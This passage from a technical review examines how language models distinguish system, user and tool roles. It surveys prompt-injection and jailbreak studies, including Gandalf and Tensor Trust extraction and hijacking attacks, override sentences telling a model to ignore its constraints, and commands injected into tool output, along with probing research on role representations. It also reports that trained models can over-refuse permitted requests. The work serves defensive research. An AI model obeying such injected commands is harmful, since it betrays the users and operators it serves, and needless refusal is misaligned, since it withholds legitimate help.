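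These negative effects change how we should read the Llama results in *Control Illusion*. Llama-3.1-8B, the model with an effect of −0.29, follows a demand less often when it is in the system message than when it comes first in the user's message, so the model must treat the two prompts differently. The simplest explanation is that it uses the role marker but gives user text more weight, the reverse of what the hierarchy requires. The control doesn't prove this, because moving a demand to the system message also puts a message boundary between the demand and the task.

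A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B's internal vectors could also predict, before the reply began, which demand the model would follow. It was 97 percent accurate, compared with 80 percent for a classifier given only the kind of conflict, its direction and the style of the two messages. This suggests the outcome was largely settled by then, but a probe that predicts the outcome does not necessarily identify which demand came from the system.

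### Shortcuts learned in place of roles

Developers can train a model to follow the hierarchy, but the training examples may contain other patterns that are easier to learn than the tags. In most such data, attacks appear only in the less trusted role, so a model can succeed by recognizing the typical wording of an attack.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, tested for this with GPT-3.5. The system message told the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for specific investment advice, and the user made one. The researchers then added a sentence telling the model to ignore the constraints, placing it in either the user message or the system message. The original model refused 100 percent of the time when the sentence was in the user message and 74 percent when it was in the system message. After fine-tuning on instruction-hierarchy data, it refused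 99.8 and 99.2 percent of the time, respectively. Both versions would have scored very well on a test with attacks only in the user message, but the fine-tuned one refused at almost the same rate wherever the sentence appeared.

For their main experiments, they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 attack-free examples in which the user text could be read as a request or as data. If the system message asks whether a question calls for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical answer, and the user writes "What if humans could live forever?", the right output is "Hypothetical". They then tested the model on attacks from two online games, Gandalf and Tensor Trust, in which players try to extract a secret or make the model grant access. The table shows the percentage of attacks it resisted.

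| Attack | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | With swapped examples added | With a position gap, no swapped examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, summarization | 10 | 90 | 94 | 85 |
| Gandalf, ignore instructions | 0 | 86 | 94 | 94 |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | 4 | 33 | 96 | 62 |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | 4 | 33 | 72 | 37 |

**Type of task.** The fine-tuned model still failed against some easy attacks. When the system message told it to check for a password, it instead followed a user message asking for a grammar check of the sentence "Access Granted". Grammar checking was similar to the system tasks in its training data. To test whether the model relied on this similarity, Wang and colleagues swapped the contents of the system and user messages. A model that used the tags should have changed its output, but the output stayed largely the same. The model was treating familiar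 kinds of task as instructions wherever they appeared. Adding swapped examples to the training data, with the correct output for the new arrangement, removed much of this reliance on task type and produced the scores in the fourth column.

**Closeness to the start.** The improved model also began to obey the user's attacks when the experimenters put general sentences, such as "You are an AI assistant", before the main instruction in the system message. The same sentences did much less harm after the main instruction. In a simplified test, the system message instructed the model to say whether the user's text contained a password, and the user tried to make the reply begin with a word such as "apple". The model's accuracy fell from 100 percent to below 50 percent when the experimenters inserted the general sentences.

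Since those sentences had a meaning of their own, Wang and colleagues ran two more controls. One inserted blank tokens before the main instruction. The other left every token in place and changed only the position numbers, which encode each token's place in the sequence. In both, the farther the instruction was from the start, the less the model treated it as an instruction. The second control kept the words, the tags and their order the same, so the model had learned to give special authority to whatever came first. Internal measurements, discussed in a later section, also suggest that position affects which role a model perceives.

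**A gap in the numbering.** Wang and colleagues expected new shortcuts to keep turning up even if they added examples to counter each one, so they strengthened the difference between the roles by putting a gap between their position numbers. If the last system token has position 8, the first user token normally has position 9. With a gap of 512, it has position 521, and numbering continues from there. Every user token is then far from every system token, whatever either message contains. As with a segment embedding, the software assigns these numbers, so an attacker can't change them by typing.

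Fine-tuning with the gap reduced reliance on shortcuts but did not eliminate it. Resistance to extraction attacks rose from 33 to 62 percent, but resistance to hijacking barely improved and one of the Gandalf scores fell slightly. On Gemma-2-9B, resistance to extraction rose from 70 to 92 percent and resistance to hijacking from 37 to 50 percent. After training with swapped examples, models with a gap were also less affected by sentences inserted before the main instruction. Accuracy on ordinary password checks stayed within two points of standard fine-tuning. Training the embeddings of the tags themselves had little effect, which suggests that the tags were a weak signal in this setting.

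### Models trained on instruction priority

Many of these failures occurred in models released in 2023 and 2024, or in models fine-tuned on small datasets. Developers have since trained larger models on far more varied conflicts. OpenAI trains its models to follow the ranking in its *Model Spec*. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) describe exercises they used to train the company's GPT-5-Mini to do this.

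In each training exercise, a trusted message contains a simple instruction, such as to output valid JSON, and a short program checks the response. Another model writes the less trusted message, testing attacks on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revising them based on the results. After this training, average compliance across 16 tests rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent. Human attackers who could keep refining their attempts succeeded on 11.7 percent of tasks, down from 36.2 percent. Compliance stayed at 86 percent when system and developer messages conflicted.

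Guo and colleagues tried to keep the model from learning to refuse every request that looks forbidden. Some training exercises contain such a request but the trusted message allows it, such as revealing a password that "is not confidential", and refusing counts as a failure. Without these exercises, average compliance was slightly higher, at 95.7 percent, but the score on tests of needless refusal fell from 95.0 to 83.1 percent, so a compliance score alone would have favored the model that refused too much. The model could still have learned partly to recognize the wording of attacks, because the attacks in training were always in the less trusted message. Moving the same attack sentences into the system message, as Wang and colleagues did with GPT-3.5, would test this.

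*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) compared 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions. In some, a user's request conflicted with the system message. In others, an instruction was injected into tool output, such as an email or a web page, that the user had asked the model to process. The table shows the percentage of conflicts in which selected models upheld the more trusted instruction. Its last two columns break down the tool conflicts by what the injected text tried to change.

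| Model | System over user | User over tool | Tool text tries to change the format | Tool text tries to obtain or send information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3 | 97.2 | 87.6 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6 | 93.0 | 87.0 | 100.0 |
| GLM 5 | 86.3 | 71.9 | 38.0 | 90.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7 | 61.2 | 52.8 | 46.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1 | 33.7 | 11.1 | 49.2 |
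| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4 | 5.4 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6 | 69.6 | 49.8 | 80.3 |

The best models do much better than those in *Control Illusion*, even allowing for the different tests. But these figures measure compliance without isolating the marker's effect, because the benchmark doesn't move the same instruction to a trusted role. The +0.45 for Gemma-4-31B is better evidence that at least one recent model gives system text more weight because of its role. Models can also follow priorities without relying on roles. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) labels each instruction within a single message with a numerical privilege level, so the role tag can't settle any conflicts between them.

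GLM 5 resisted 90.8 percent of attempts to obtain or send information but only 38.0 percent of attempts to change the format of its answer. The two rates should be closer if it ignored commands just because they appeared in tool text. It may detect dangerous requests by their content, or it may identify the text as coming from a tool but still follow requests it classifies as harmless, such as answering in another language.

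Warnings in the system message help to separate these possibilities. Grok 4.20 upheld the user's instructions in 31.0 percent of tool conflicts without a warning and in 88.9 percent with a detailed warning about injected instructions. It must have been able to identify most of the injected commands, by their role or their wording, so many of its failures without the warning probably didn't happen because it failed to recognize them. Qwen 3 235B stayed at about 5 percent with or without the warning, which could mean that it couldn't identify the commands or that it identified them but ignored the warning.

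## Probing studies of role at each layer

Researchers also train a linear probe at each layer to detect the role in a model's internal vectors, because the model's output can't show whether it misread the role. These probes give the most detailed evidence on how far through the layers a marker stays readable, but they can also score well by detecting another difference between text in different roles.

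### How a linear probe works

To build a probe, researchers run many prompts through a model and save the residual stream at one layer, say layer 20. They label each saved vector h, for example with 1 if the token is in a user message and 0 if it is in a tool message. The model's own weights stay fixed. The probe is a separate classifier that computes

score = w · h + b,

where w has one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. Most studies use logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible.

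Suppose h has only two numbers, and training produces w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. If "forward" has the vector (1.2, 0.4) in the user's request, its score is 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the probe gives an 82 percent probability that the word belongs to the user. If it has the vector (0.1, 0.9) in the attacker's email, its score is −1.2 and the probability is 23 percent.

A probe with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred training examples whatever their labels are, so a good score on those examples means little. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) showed this in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, using a model that operates web pages. They shuffled the labels at random and trained a probe on 107,520 numbers per example. The probe separated the training examples perfectly, but its AUROC on new examples was 0.492. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one,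 so guessing gives 0.5.

A probe's high score on new examples shows that a linear classifier can recover the label from that layer, for inputs of that kind. It doesn't show that later layers use the information, or that one fixed signal lasts through the model. Researchers train a new probe at every layer, so a marker could be encoded in one direction at layer 5 and in another at layer 25, and both probes would succeed. After one layer of attention, a token's vector almost always depends on the tag before it, so later gains in accuracy mostly mean that the information has become easier for a linear classifier to read, not that the model is acquiring new information.

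A probe at one token may also pick up information about text elsewhere. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) recovered the subject, verb and object of a sentence from the vector at its final period. A probe at the end of a prompt could therefore identify the role of an email even if the vectors at the email's own tokens don't encode that role.

### Segment vectors in BERT

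BERT is a natural place to start because every token in it carries a segment vector, but no published study appears to probe these vectors layer by layer. *What do you mean, BERT?* came closest. Its formula for the output includes the original segment vector, which each normalization step multiplies by a learned factor and divides by a measure of the spread of the vector being normalized. It also found that a word's vector differed noticeably depending on whether the word was in the first or second sentence. But it examined only the last layer, and it avoided trained probes because of doubts about what they measure.

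Other studies probed BERT's layers for different properties. *How Does BERT Answer Questions?* (2019) tested whether each layer encoded the type of question and which sentence contained the answer. *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (2021) found that separators and periods carried much of the information about position through the layers. Because sentence A always comes before sentence B, a segment probe could have scored well by detecting position alone.

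### Tags, segment embeddings and rotation compared

In their work on ASIDE, Zverev and colleagues made the most direct comparison of markers across layers. They used four versions of Llama 3.1 8B. One was the base model, trained only to continue text. They fine-tuned the other three on the same instruction-following examples, none of which contained attacks. All three had role tags and a written description of the prompt's two parts. The "ordinary" version had only these, while the second added segment embeddings (ISE) and the third added ASIDE's rotation.

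Zverev and colleagues took their probing prompts from Alpaca, a dataset that pairs instructions with inputs. In one item, the instruction is to add an adjective to the input sentence "My phone is powerful." In half of the 517 prompts, they replaced the input with an instruction from elsewhere in the dataset, so the data field might contain a request to write a paragraph. They saved the vector at every token of the two fields and labeled it as instruction or data. For each layer, they trained a logistic classifier on 70 percent of the data and tested it on the rest.

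The replaced inputs limit how accurate a probe can be from wording alone. Suppose half the prompts have replaced inputs, the two fields contain equal numbers of tokens, and a probe recognizes instruction-like wording perfectly but has no other information. It could classify every token correctly in the unchanged prompts but only half of them in the prompts with replaced inputs, where both fields contain instructions, for an overall accuracy of 75 percent.

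With ISE and ASIDE, the probe was 100 percent accurate on the input embeddings, before any layer had run. With the base and ordinary versions, the probe could reliably separate instructions from data only after several layers. In ISE's later layers, accuracy fell to about the level of the ordinary version. Accuracy stayed highest with ASIDE throughout. Zverev and colleagues report essentially the same findings for the other Llama, Qwen and Mistral models they tested.

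The perfect starting score is unsurprising for ISE, which shifts all data tokens in the same direction. It is less obvious for ASIDE, because rotation moves each token differently. If every vector in the vocabulary had an exact opposite, no linear probe could separate the original vectors from the rotated ones. The probe's success suggests that the vectors have a nonzero average and that the rotation changes its direction.

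The rise in probe accuracy for the ordinary version doesn't necessarily show that the model uses its tags. In these prompts, the instruction came first, in the system message, labeled "Instruction:", and the data followed in the user message, labeled "Input:". The probe could have picked up any of these cues. The base model makes this explanation more plausible, since a probe could also tell instructions from data there after several layers, even though that model had never been trained on the tags.

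Position alone can't explain the differences between the versions, because all of them received the two fields in the same order. Role is easier to read from ASIDE's later layers, and this must be due to the rotation or to what the model learned to do with it. By the same reasoning, the segment embedding gave the later probes almost nothing beyond what tags, wording and position already provided. This supports the suspicion behind AIR that a signal added only at the input weakens as it passes through the layers. But dilution may not be the only cause. The tags already marked the data and the training examples contained no attacks, so training gave the model little pressure to preserve a second signal with the same content.

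Zverev and colleagues don't specify whether they held out whole prompts or individual tokens for testing. If they held out tokens, they trained the probe on other tokens from the test prompts, which could have raised all four versions' scores.

They also checked whether the fine-tuned model learned to reverse the rotation in its early layers. They ran the same prompts through the ASIDE and ordinary versions and compared the last token's vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 when vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The similarity started near 0, reached 0.8 at layer 8, and dropped to about 0.7 by the last layer. For ISE, it exceeded 0.9 at layer 9. Fine-tuning two models separately would make them differ somewhat even without a special marker, but the ISE result suggests that this accounts for only a small part of the difference between ASIDE and the ordinary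 model. The rotation therefore had a lasting effect on the last token's vector, though this comparison doesn't show how much of the effect was information about role.

### A direction for "instruction"

The probes above received the correct label for every token. In another experiment, Zverev and colleagues tested whether a model represents an injected command as if it were an instruction. They trained a classifier to distinguish texts from Alpaca's instruction field from texts in its input field, using the vector at each text's middle token at layer 15, where the classifier worked best. They count the "instruction" concept as active at a token if the token's vector has a positive component along the direction defined by the classifier's weights.

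They then measured the concept on 1,000 items from the SEP dataset, each with an unrelated test command in the data.

| Tokens | Ordinary version | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens in the data field | 12% active | 5% active |
| Tokens of the injected command | 39% active | 15% active |

In the ordinary version, the concept was more than three times as common in the injected command as in the data field overall. Some of the command's tokens therefore resembled real instructions at layer 15, despite the data tags around them. ASIDE reduced the concept's frequency in both the command and the data field by about 60 percent.

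The two columns measure slightly different things, because the ASIDE classifier could use rotation as well as wording to recognize data. Zverev and colleagues trained it on Alpaca inputs that they had rotated, as the software would in use. The ordinary version had no rotation, so its classifier had to find another difference. Some of the drop from 39 to 15 percent may therefore come from the ASIDE classifier detecting rotation. But a classifier that responded only to rotation would have been active on almost none of the injected tokens, since the model had rotated all of them. The remaining 15 percent suggests that instruction-like wording still had some influence.

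### Reading the assigned role

A role probe can also test whether a model represents what the user wants it to do with a piece of text. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, wrote requests that either authorized a command or treated it as material to process. In one pair, one request told the model to execute a command to add 24 and 76, and the other asked it to summarize a note containing that command. Each request also had a version with the command in quotation marks. The experiment combined 60 commands, six phrasings of the request, two roles and two formats, for a total of 1,440 prompts. Yu and colleagues call the command's role in the request "source role", but it is the assigned role as defined earlier. The command was always in the user message, so the role tag never changed, and only the wording of the request determined whether the command was an instruction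 or data.

The probes were trained on vectors from Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, taken at the last token before the model's reply. For comparison, a second classifier received only seven surface features, including length, position, the number of punctuation marks and the presence of quotation marks. The table shows the AUROC for each.

| What was new in the test prompts | Qwen | Llama | Surface features only |
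|---|---|---|---|
| The commands | 0.962 | 0.955 | 0.534 |
| The way of phrasing the request | 0.951 | 0.943 | 0.521 |
| The pairing of role and quotation marks, reversed | 0.924 | 0.918 | 0.508 |
| Control with randomly shuffled labels | 0.501 | 0.498 | 0.499 |

The hardest test reversed the pairing. If the training prompts put quotation marks around data but not around instructions, for example, the test prompts did the opposite. A probe that relied on quotation marks would rank the test cases in the wrong order and score below 0.5. The probes scored above 0.9, so they must have relied mainly on something else.

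The surface features' score of 0.508 rules out less than it might suggest, because those features leave out the words of the request, which determine the label. A classifier that had access to words like "execute" and "summarize" would probably have done very well. The test with new phrasings addresses this problem better, because the probe had to identify the role from phrasings absent from its training data.

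Even so, at the last token before the action, the probe may be detecting whether the model is about to calculate or summarize, rather than a role attached to the command. Results from other positions give some evidence of a signal in the text itself. In Qwen at layer 20, the AUROC was 0.972 at the last token, 0.842 for the average vector over an injected command, and 0.504 at a random token in the context. The corresponding scores for Llama at layer 22 were 0.955, 0.835 and 0.502.

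Yu and colleagues also measured how readability changes with depth in two other sets of prompts. The probe's task was to distinguish instructions from data in tool output in one set, and trusted system memory from untrusted memory retrieved by the software in the other. Each set used 60 contents and six pairs of templates. The table gives the accuracy for Qwen-2.5-7B, first on new contents in templates used to train the probe, and then on a template left out of its training.

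| Layer | Tool output, familiar templates | Tool output, new template | Memory, familiar templates | Memory, new template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.6% | 50.0% | 57.8% | 50.3% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 70.8% | 58.6% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 83.6% | 72.2% |
| 12 | 100% | 100% | 90.8% | 81.4% |
| 16 | 100% | 100% | 94.7% | 87.2% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 97.5% | 91.1% |
| 24 | 99.9% | 100% | 99.2% | 95.3% |

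At layer 0, the tool-output probe was nearly perfect on familiar templates but no better than chance on a new one, because it had learned to recognize the templates. By layer 4 it also worked on the new template, so the vectors by then had something in common across templates. The memory probe improved much more slowly with depth and was most accurate at layer 24. The layer at which role becomes readable therefore depends on which distinction the experiment uses and how strict the test is, so a layer number from one study shouldn't be generalized to every role distinction.

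### Removing information about the channel

Commands from different kinds of sources also look different, so a probe trained on several kinds might learn to identify the source and infer the role from it. Yu and colleagues tested this with 120 examples covering three channels, their term for external sources such as tool output, Slack messages and stored memory. Each channel appeared in both roles.

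A classifier identified the channel from Qwen's layer 20 vectors with 98.5 percent accuracy. Yu and colleagues then removed the directions that distinguished the channels. If P is the projection onto those directions, the new vector is

h′ = h − Ph.

The AUROC for role was 0.972 before the removal and 0.958 after it, a drop too small to interpret with 120 examples. The direction separating the two roles was 81.2 degrees from the channel directions, so only about cos²(81.2°) = 2.3 percent of its squared length lay in the subspace they span. The role probe could therefore hardly have depended on a linear signal of the channel.

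The result was similar with other prompt layouts. In the base version of Qwen, the AUROC at layer 24 fell from 0.912 to 0.887. A base model gets little or no training in following chat roles, so the assigned role may be readable mainly because the model represents the meaning of the request.

The channel is closer to provenance than the assigned role is, and a probe identified it with 98.5 percent accuracy at layer 20. But Slack messages and stored memories differ in format and wording, so this probe doesn't isolate a marker either, and its accuracy doesn't establish that provenance survives to that layer. Yu and colleagues also used patching, discussed in a later section, to test whether changing the role signal affects the model's choice of tool.

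### What else a probe can detect

Several studies from 2026 show that a probe can easily score well for the wrong reason. Most concern probes that detect injected commands rather than roles, but the same kinds of error can affect role probes.

**Appearance.** Li and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that processes images and text, recorded sequences of steps on websites. In some steps, they placed a banner with a malicious command over the screenshot. A probe distinguished these steps from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998. The researchers then applied the same probe to other banners with the same position, font and color.

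| Banner on the screenshot | AUROC against clean screenshots | AUROC of the malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious command | 0.998 | – |
| Scrambled characters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless command | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Colored rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe detected meaningless characters as well as it detected the attack and couldn't distinguish between them, so its near-perfect score doesn't show that it detected the command's meaning. It may still have picked up some meaning, since it ranked the malicious command above the harmless one more often than chance. The experiment used only 20 test sequences and five harmless commands, too few to settle this. Li and colleagues recommend claiming only that the probe distinguishes clean steps from this kind of attack in this dataset.

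Li and colleagues also injected commands into the page's text and into tool results, where the probe's AUROC was only 0.705 and 0.771. A classifier given four numbers about each step scored 1.000 on both. One of those numbers was the difference in length between the prompt and its clean version, which was zero for every clean step and positive for every attack. A monitor in real use couldn't compute this difference, and the probe clearly didn't fully recover it. But the classifier's score shows that attacks and clean steps differed in length as well as content, so a high score for the probe would not have been evidence that it recognized attacks. When Li and colleagues compared the attacks with harmless insertions of roughly the same length, the probe tended to rank the harmless text higher, with AUROCs of 0.355 and 0.362.

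Message length can confound role probes. User requests are often short, while a tool may return a whole web page. A probe trained on ordinary conversations could learn this difference in length, which could be mistaken for a lasting trace of the role tag.

**Dataset identity.** Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 collections containing about 105,000 harmless and malicious prompts. Some collections contained only attacks and others only harmless text, so a probe could often predict the label from features of the collection. On Llama-3.1-8B, a probe scored 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same collections. When Fomin held out a whole collection at a time, the score fell to 0.912. On three other models, the drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

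A classifier identified which collection a prompt came from for 89.1 percent of prompts using the raw internal vectors, and for 96.6 percent using sparse features, which a tool produces by splitting each vector into many components. Fomin also tried removing the 16 directions that best identified the collection. Unlike the channel removal by Yu and colleagues, this made the probe slightly worse on new collections, by 1.75 percentage points on average. The effect ranged from a loss of 34 points on one collection to a gain of 21 on another. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The signals for attack and collection overlapped, so removing directions couldn't cleanly separate them.

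*Same Payload, Different Channel* (2026) trained probes to detect adversarial content in user messages and in tool descriptions. It matched the lengths of the harmful and harmless examples so that the probes could not rely on length. But a probe trained on user messages was only 50 percent accurate on tool descriptions at the deepest layer tested, and a probe trained on tool descriptions was 55 percent accurate on user messages. Each had apparently learned features specific to its own channel. Conversely, a role probe can infer the tag from the typical style of a channel.

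A conversation usually starts with system text, followed by a user message and later by tool output, so a probe can infer much about a token's role from its position. Mistaking position for the role tag is an error that is hard to detect, because the model may use position too. Wang and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models gave special authority to text near the start. In such a model, a probe that tracks position may correctly predict which text the model treats as an instruction while detecting nothing about the role tag.

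In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) compare five detection methods and discuss the critiques by Fomin and by Li and colleagues. They conclude that whether an injection is present, whether the model recognizes it and which role the model perceives are related but not equivalent. A probe for any of the three needs its own controls.

Putting the same text inside different tags prevents a role probe from relying on wording or length. Ye and colleagues excluded the tag tokens from their probes' training data because a probe could recognize them directly. They also required probes trained on artificial examples to identify the roles in real conversations. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, trained role probes on conversations made of random tokens, which have no style or meaning to learn from. On meaningful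 text, these probes still distinguished ordinary conversations from ones containing forged messages almost perfectly. The probes must have learned from the conversation's structure, which includes the tags but can also include message order.

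## Role probes when tag and wording disagree

To separate the effect of a message's role tag from that of its wording, Ye and colleagues (ICML 2026) trained probes on text in which only the tag varied, then applied them to text whose tag and wording conflicted. The probes' scores mostly followed the wording. They conclude that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", meaning in the model's internal vectors. Their results show that wording strongly affects these vectors, but not that the information from the tag is gone.

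### Training a probe on the tag alone

Ye and colleagues took 250 1,024-token passages from C4 and Dolma3, two large collections of training text. They made five copies of each passage and wrapped each copy in the tags for a different role (system, user, reasoning, assistant or tool), which produced 1,250 sequences and about 1.28 million tokens. If the word "class" in an advertisement for a barbecue class has a different vector under the user tag than under the tool tag, the difference must come from the tag.

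Position in the sequence could still have indicated the role, because many chat templates put the reasoning before the answer in the assistant's message. The researchers therefore put random filler of varying length in the reasoning section before the answer text, and matching filler before the tag for the other roles.

At each layer, they trained a version of the logistic probe that handles several classes. It has one set of weights w and one constant b per role, and computes the probability that a token with vector h has role r:

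P(r | h) = e^(w_r · h + b_r) / (the sum of the same expression over all roles).

A token's *Userness* is the probability that the probe assigns to the user role. Toolness, Assistantness and Systemness work the same way, and *CoTness* (from "chain of thought", a model's written reasoning) is the probability of the reasoning role. The probabilities add up to 1 and there is no "none of these" option, so the probe has to divide the full probability among the roles even for text without a tag. Most of the published scores come from a middle layer.

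Ye and colleagues checked the probes on real conversations and also required them to be accurate on new web text. A probe that meets this requirement is evidence that the tag's signal persists, because it can do so only if the content tokens carry a linear signal of their tag at that layer, at least when the wording is neutral. The signal's strength varies by role and model. Ye and colleagues found that user and assistant text were easy to separate in every model they tested, but reasoning text was easy to separate in fewer models. In gpt-oss-20b, all the roles were especially easy to separate.

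### One conversation under three sets of tags

Ye and colleagues first used a short conversation in which a user asks gpt-oss-20b how to grow tomatoes. The conversation contains two questions, the model's reasoning about each, and its two answers. They ran it with the correct tags, with no tags, and with the whole conversation inside a single pair of user tags.

| Original role of the text, and the matching score | Correct tags | No tags | Everything in user tags |
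|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (CoTness) | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| User's questions (Userness) | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Assistant's answers (Assistantness) | 96% | 92% | 92% |

With the correct tags, the questions had a CoTness of only 3 percent and the answers 5 percent, so the probe worked on a real conversation. Removing the tags hardly changed any of the scores. When the reasoning was placed inside user tags, it still had a CoTness of 85 percent and a Userness of 2 percent. So something in the text besides its tag moves the vectors in the same direction as the reasoning tag.

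Ye and colleagues identify this as style, and small details can contribute to it. In gpt-oss-20b's template, reasoning begins immediately after a tag, so a first word "The" has no space before it. The tokenizer treats this "The" as a different token from one preceded by a space, and only the version without a space strongly raised CoTness. The parts of the conversation also differ in meaning and order. The reasoning discusses the user in the third person, and each answer follows a question. Removing the tags leaves these differences in place, so the test shows the combined effect of style, meaning and order.

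### Four models, layer by layer

A larger test used 200 conversations from two public collections, OpenAssistant and ToxicChat. Ye and colleagues kept the users' messages but had each model generate its own replies, so that the assistant text was in that model's usual style. They then put whole conversations inside tool tags, which creates the same conflict as an email or web page containing a command that sounds like it came from the user. The table gives the scores for the user's text.

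| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in user tags | Toolness in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 3.8% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 5.3% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 4.1% | 19.5% |

If the tag alone determined these scores, text in tool tags would have a Userness near 0 percent and a Toolness near 100 percent. Assistant text was at least as resistant to the wrong tag, with an Assistantness between 85 and 98 percent.

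The tag still raised the Toolness of user text in all four models, by 6 to 15 percentage points. Near 100 percent, a small change in percentage points can be a large change in odds. In gpt-oss-20b, the probability of "user" fell from 99.7 to 87.6 percent, so the odds fell from about 332 to 1 to about 7 to 1, a factor of 47. In the other three models, the odds fell by a factor of 1.3 to 2. These figures are rough because they come from averages over many tokens, but the tag clearly changed the score in gpt-oss-20b by a large amount, even though "user" remained the most probable role.

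Ye and colleagues also trained a probe at every layer to see whether tags regain influence deeper in the network. By this measure, tags do not. In all four models, text in the wrong tags scores close to correctly tagged text from the early layers to the last, and untagged text often scores between the two. Ye and colleagues call tags "weak offsets" to a dominant style vector, but elsewhere write that the tag's influence vanishes. The first description fits the data better, since the wrong tag lowers the score and the right one raises it.

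### Position and perceived system status

Position appears to be the strongest cue for the system role. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted gpt-oss-20b's standard system prompt, correctly tagged, at token 100. Systemness was close to 100 percent for the untagged text at the very beginning and fell almost steadily from there. The real system prompt scored about 5 percent, much like the untagged text just before it. If the tag determined systemness, the score should have jumped at that point.

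The probe's training examples placed every role at the same positions, so the probe can't have learned from its labels that early text is system text. The model must represent early text and system-tagged text similarly, probably because system text almost always comes first in the model's training data. This fits what Wang and colleagues found in their fine-tuned models.

Systemness was also somewhat related to behavior. On 160 prompts from Geng and colleagues in which the system and user messages conflict, the ratio of Systemness to Userness predicted with an AUROC of 0.74 whether the model would follow the user's instruction. Predicting from the number of tokens gave 0.59, and shuffled labels gave 0.52.

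The position result comes from one model, and others may differ. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, varied only how instructions reached 14 open models. When a policy placed first, in the system message, conflicted with later instructions, every Qwen model usually followed the later instructions, but gpt-oss followed the policy in most of the cases where it acted.

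### How a probe can miss the tag

The conflict tests measure the vectors only along the directions that the probes learned from neutral text, so they could miss information about the tag that is readable along a different direction, as an invented example shows.

Suppose each token's vector at some layer has only two numbers. The reasoning tag adds (1, 1) to the vector of every token in its message, and the user tag adds (−1, −1). Wording that sounds like reasoning adds (4, 0), wording that sounds like a user adds (−4, 0), and neutral web text adds nothing. On neutral text, only the tag changes the numbers, and it changes both equally. If both are equally noisy, the best probe for neutral text gives them equal weight, so its score is their sum.

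| Wording | Tag | Vector | Probe's score | Probability of "reasoning" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Reasoning | (5, 1) | 6 | 99.8% |
| Reasoning | None | (4, 0) | 4 | 98.2% |
| Reasoning | User | (3, −1) | 2 | 88.1% |
| User | User | (−5, −1) | −6 | 0.2% |

The first three rows look much like the real results, in that the probe classifies the text as reasoning whatever its tag. Yet the second number identifies the tag in every row, so a probe that used only that number would recover the tag perfectly. Training the first probe on neutral text did not teach it to ignore the number that wording also affects.

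Ye and colleagues write that the model doesn't separately represent text tagged as reasoning and text that sounds like reasoning, and that both activate the same internal feature. In a footnote, they weaken this to the same feature "up to overlapping linear projections". Tag and wording overlap in this sense in the invented example, but they are still easy to tell apart. The overlap therefore doesn't support the stronger claim that sounding like a role is indistinguishable from having its tag.

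The overlap is still important. In several models and at many layers, reasoning-like text moves toward the reasoning tag and user-like text toward the user tag. Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so the models evidently represent something that wording and tags share. Later layers may rely mainly on this shared part, in which case Ye and colleagues' account of prompt injection could be right even if a separate trace of the tag survives.

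### An experiment that would decide

To test whether such a trace exists, a study would have to vary tag and wording independently and train a probe to recover only the tag. It could rewrite the same content in the style of a user's request, a model's reasoning, an assistant's answer and a tool's output, and put every version inside every tag at matched positions. Each style would appear equally often under each tag, so neither style nor subject could help the probe identify the tag. The test set would need new content and, ideally, pairings of style and tag absent from the training data.

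With five tags, guessing gives 20 percent accuracy. If the probe stayed far above that in deep layers, even on text whose wording contradicted its tag, the tag would have survived but the model would be giving it too little weight. The model would then need training to use the tag. If accuracy fell to 20 percent whenever the wording and tag conflicted, Ye and colleagues would be right that the boundary is gone, at least in a form that a linear classifier can detect. In that case, the prompt would need a stronger marker.

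Existing studies cover parts of this design. Yu and colleagues reversed the pairing of role and quotation marks between training and testing, but for the assigned role and not the tag. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, tested the tag without any conflicting style. They wrote 150 neutral descriptions of 49 to 65 tokens, with no instructions and no first or second person, and placed each one in an assistant, user or system message. They then compared the three resulting vectors at each layer. Let D(U, S) be the distance between the user and system versions, and so on for the other pairs. Their measure for the assistant role is

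R = D(U, S) / (the average of D(A, U) and D(A, S)).

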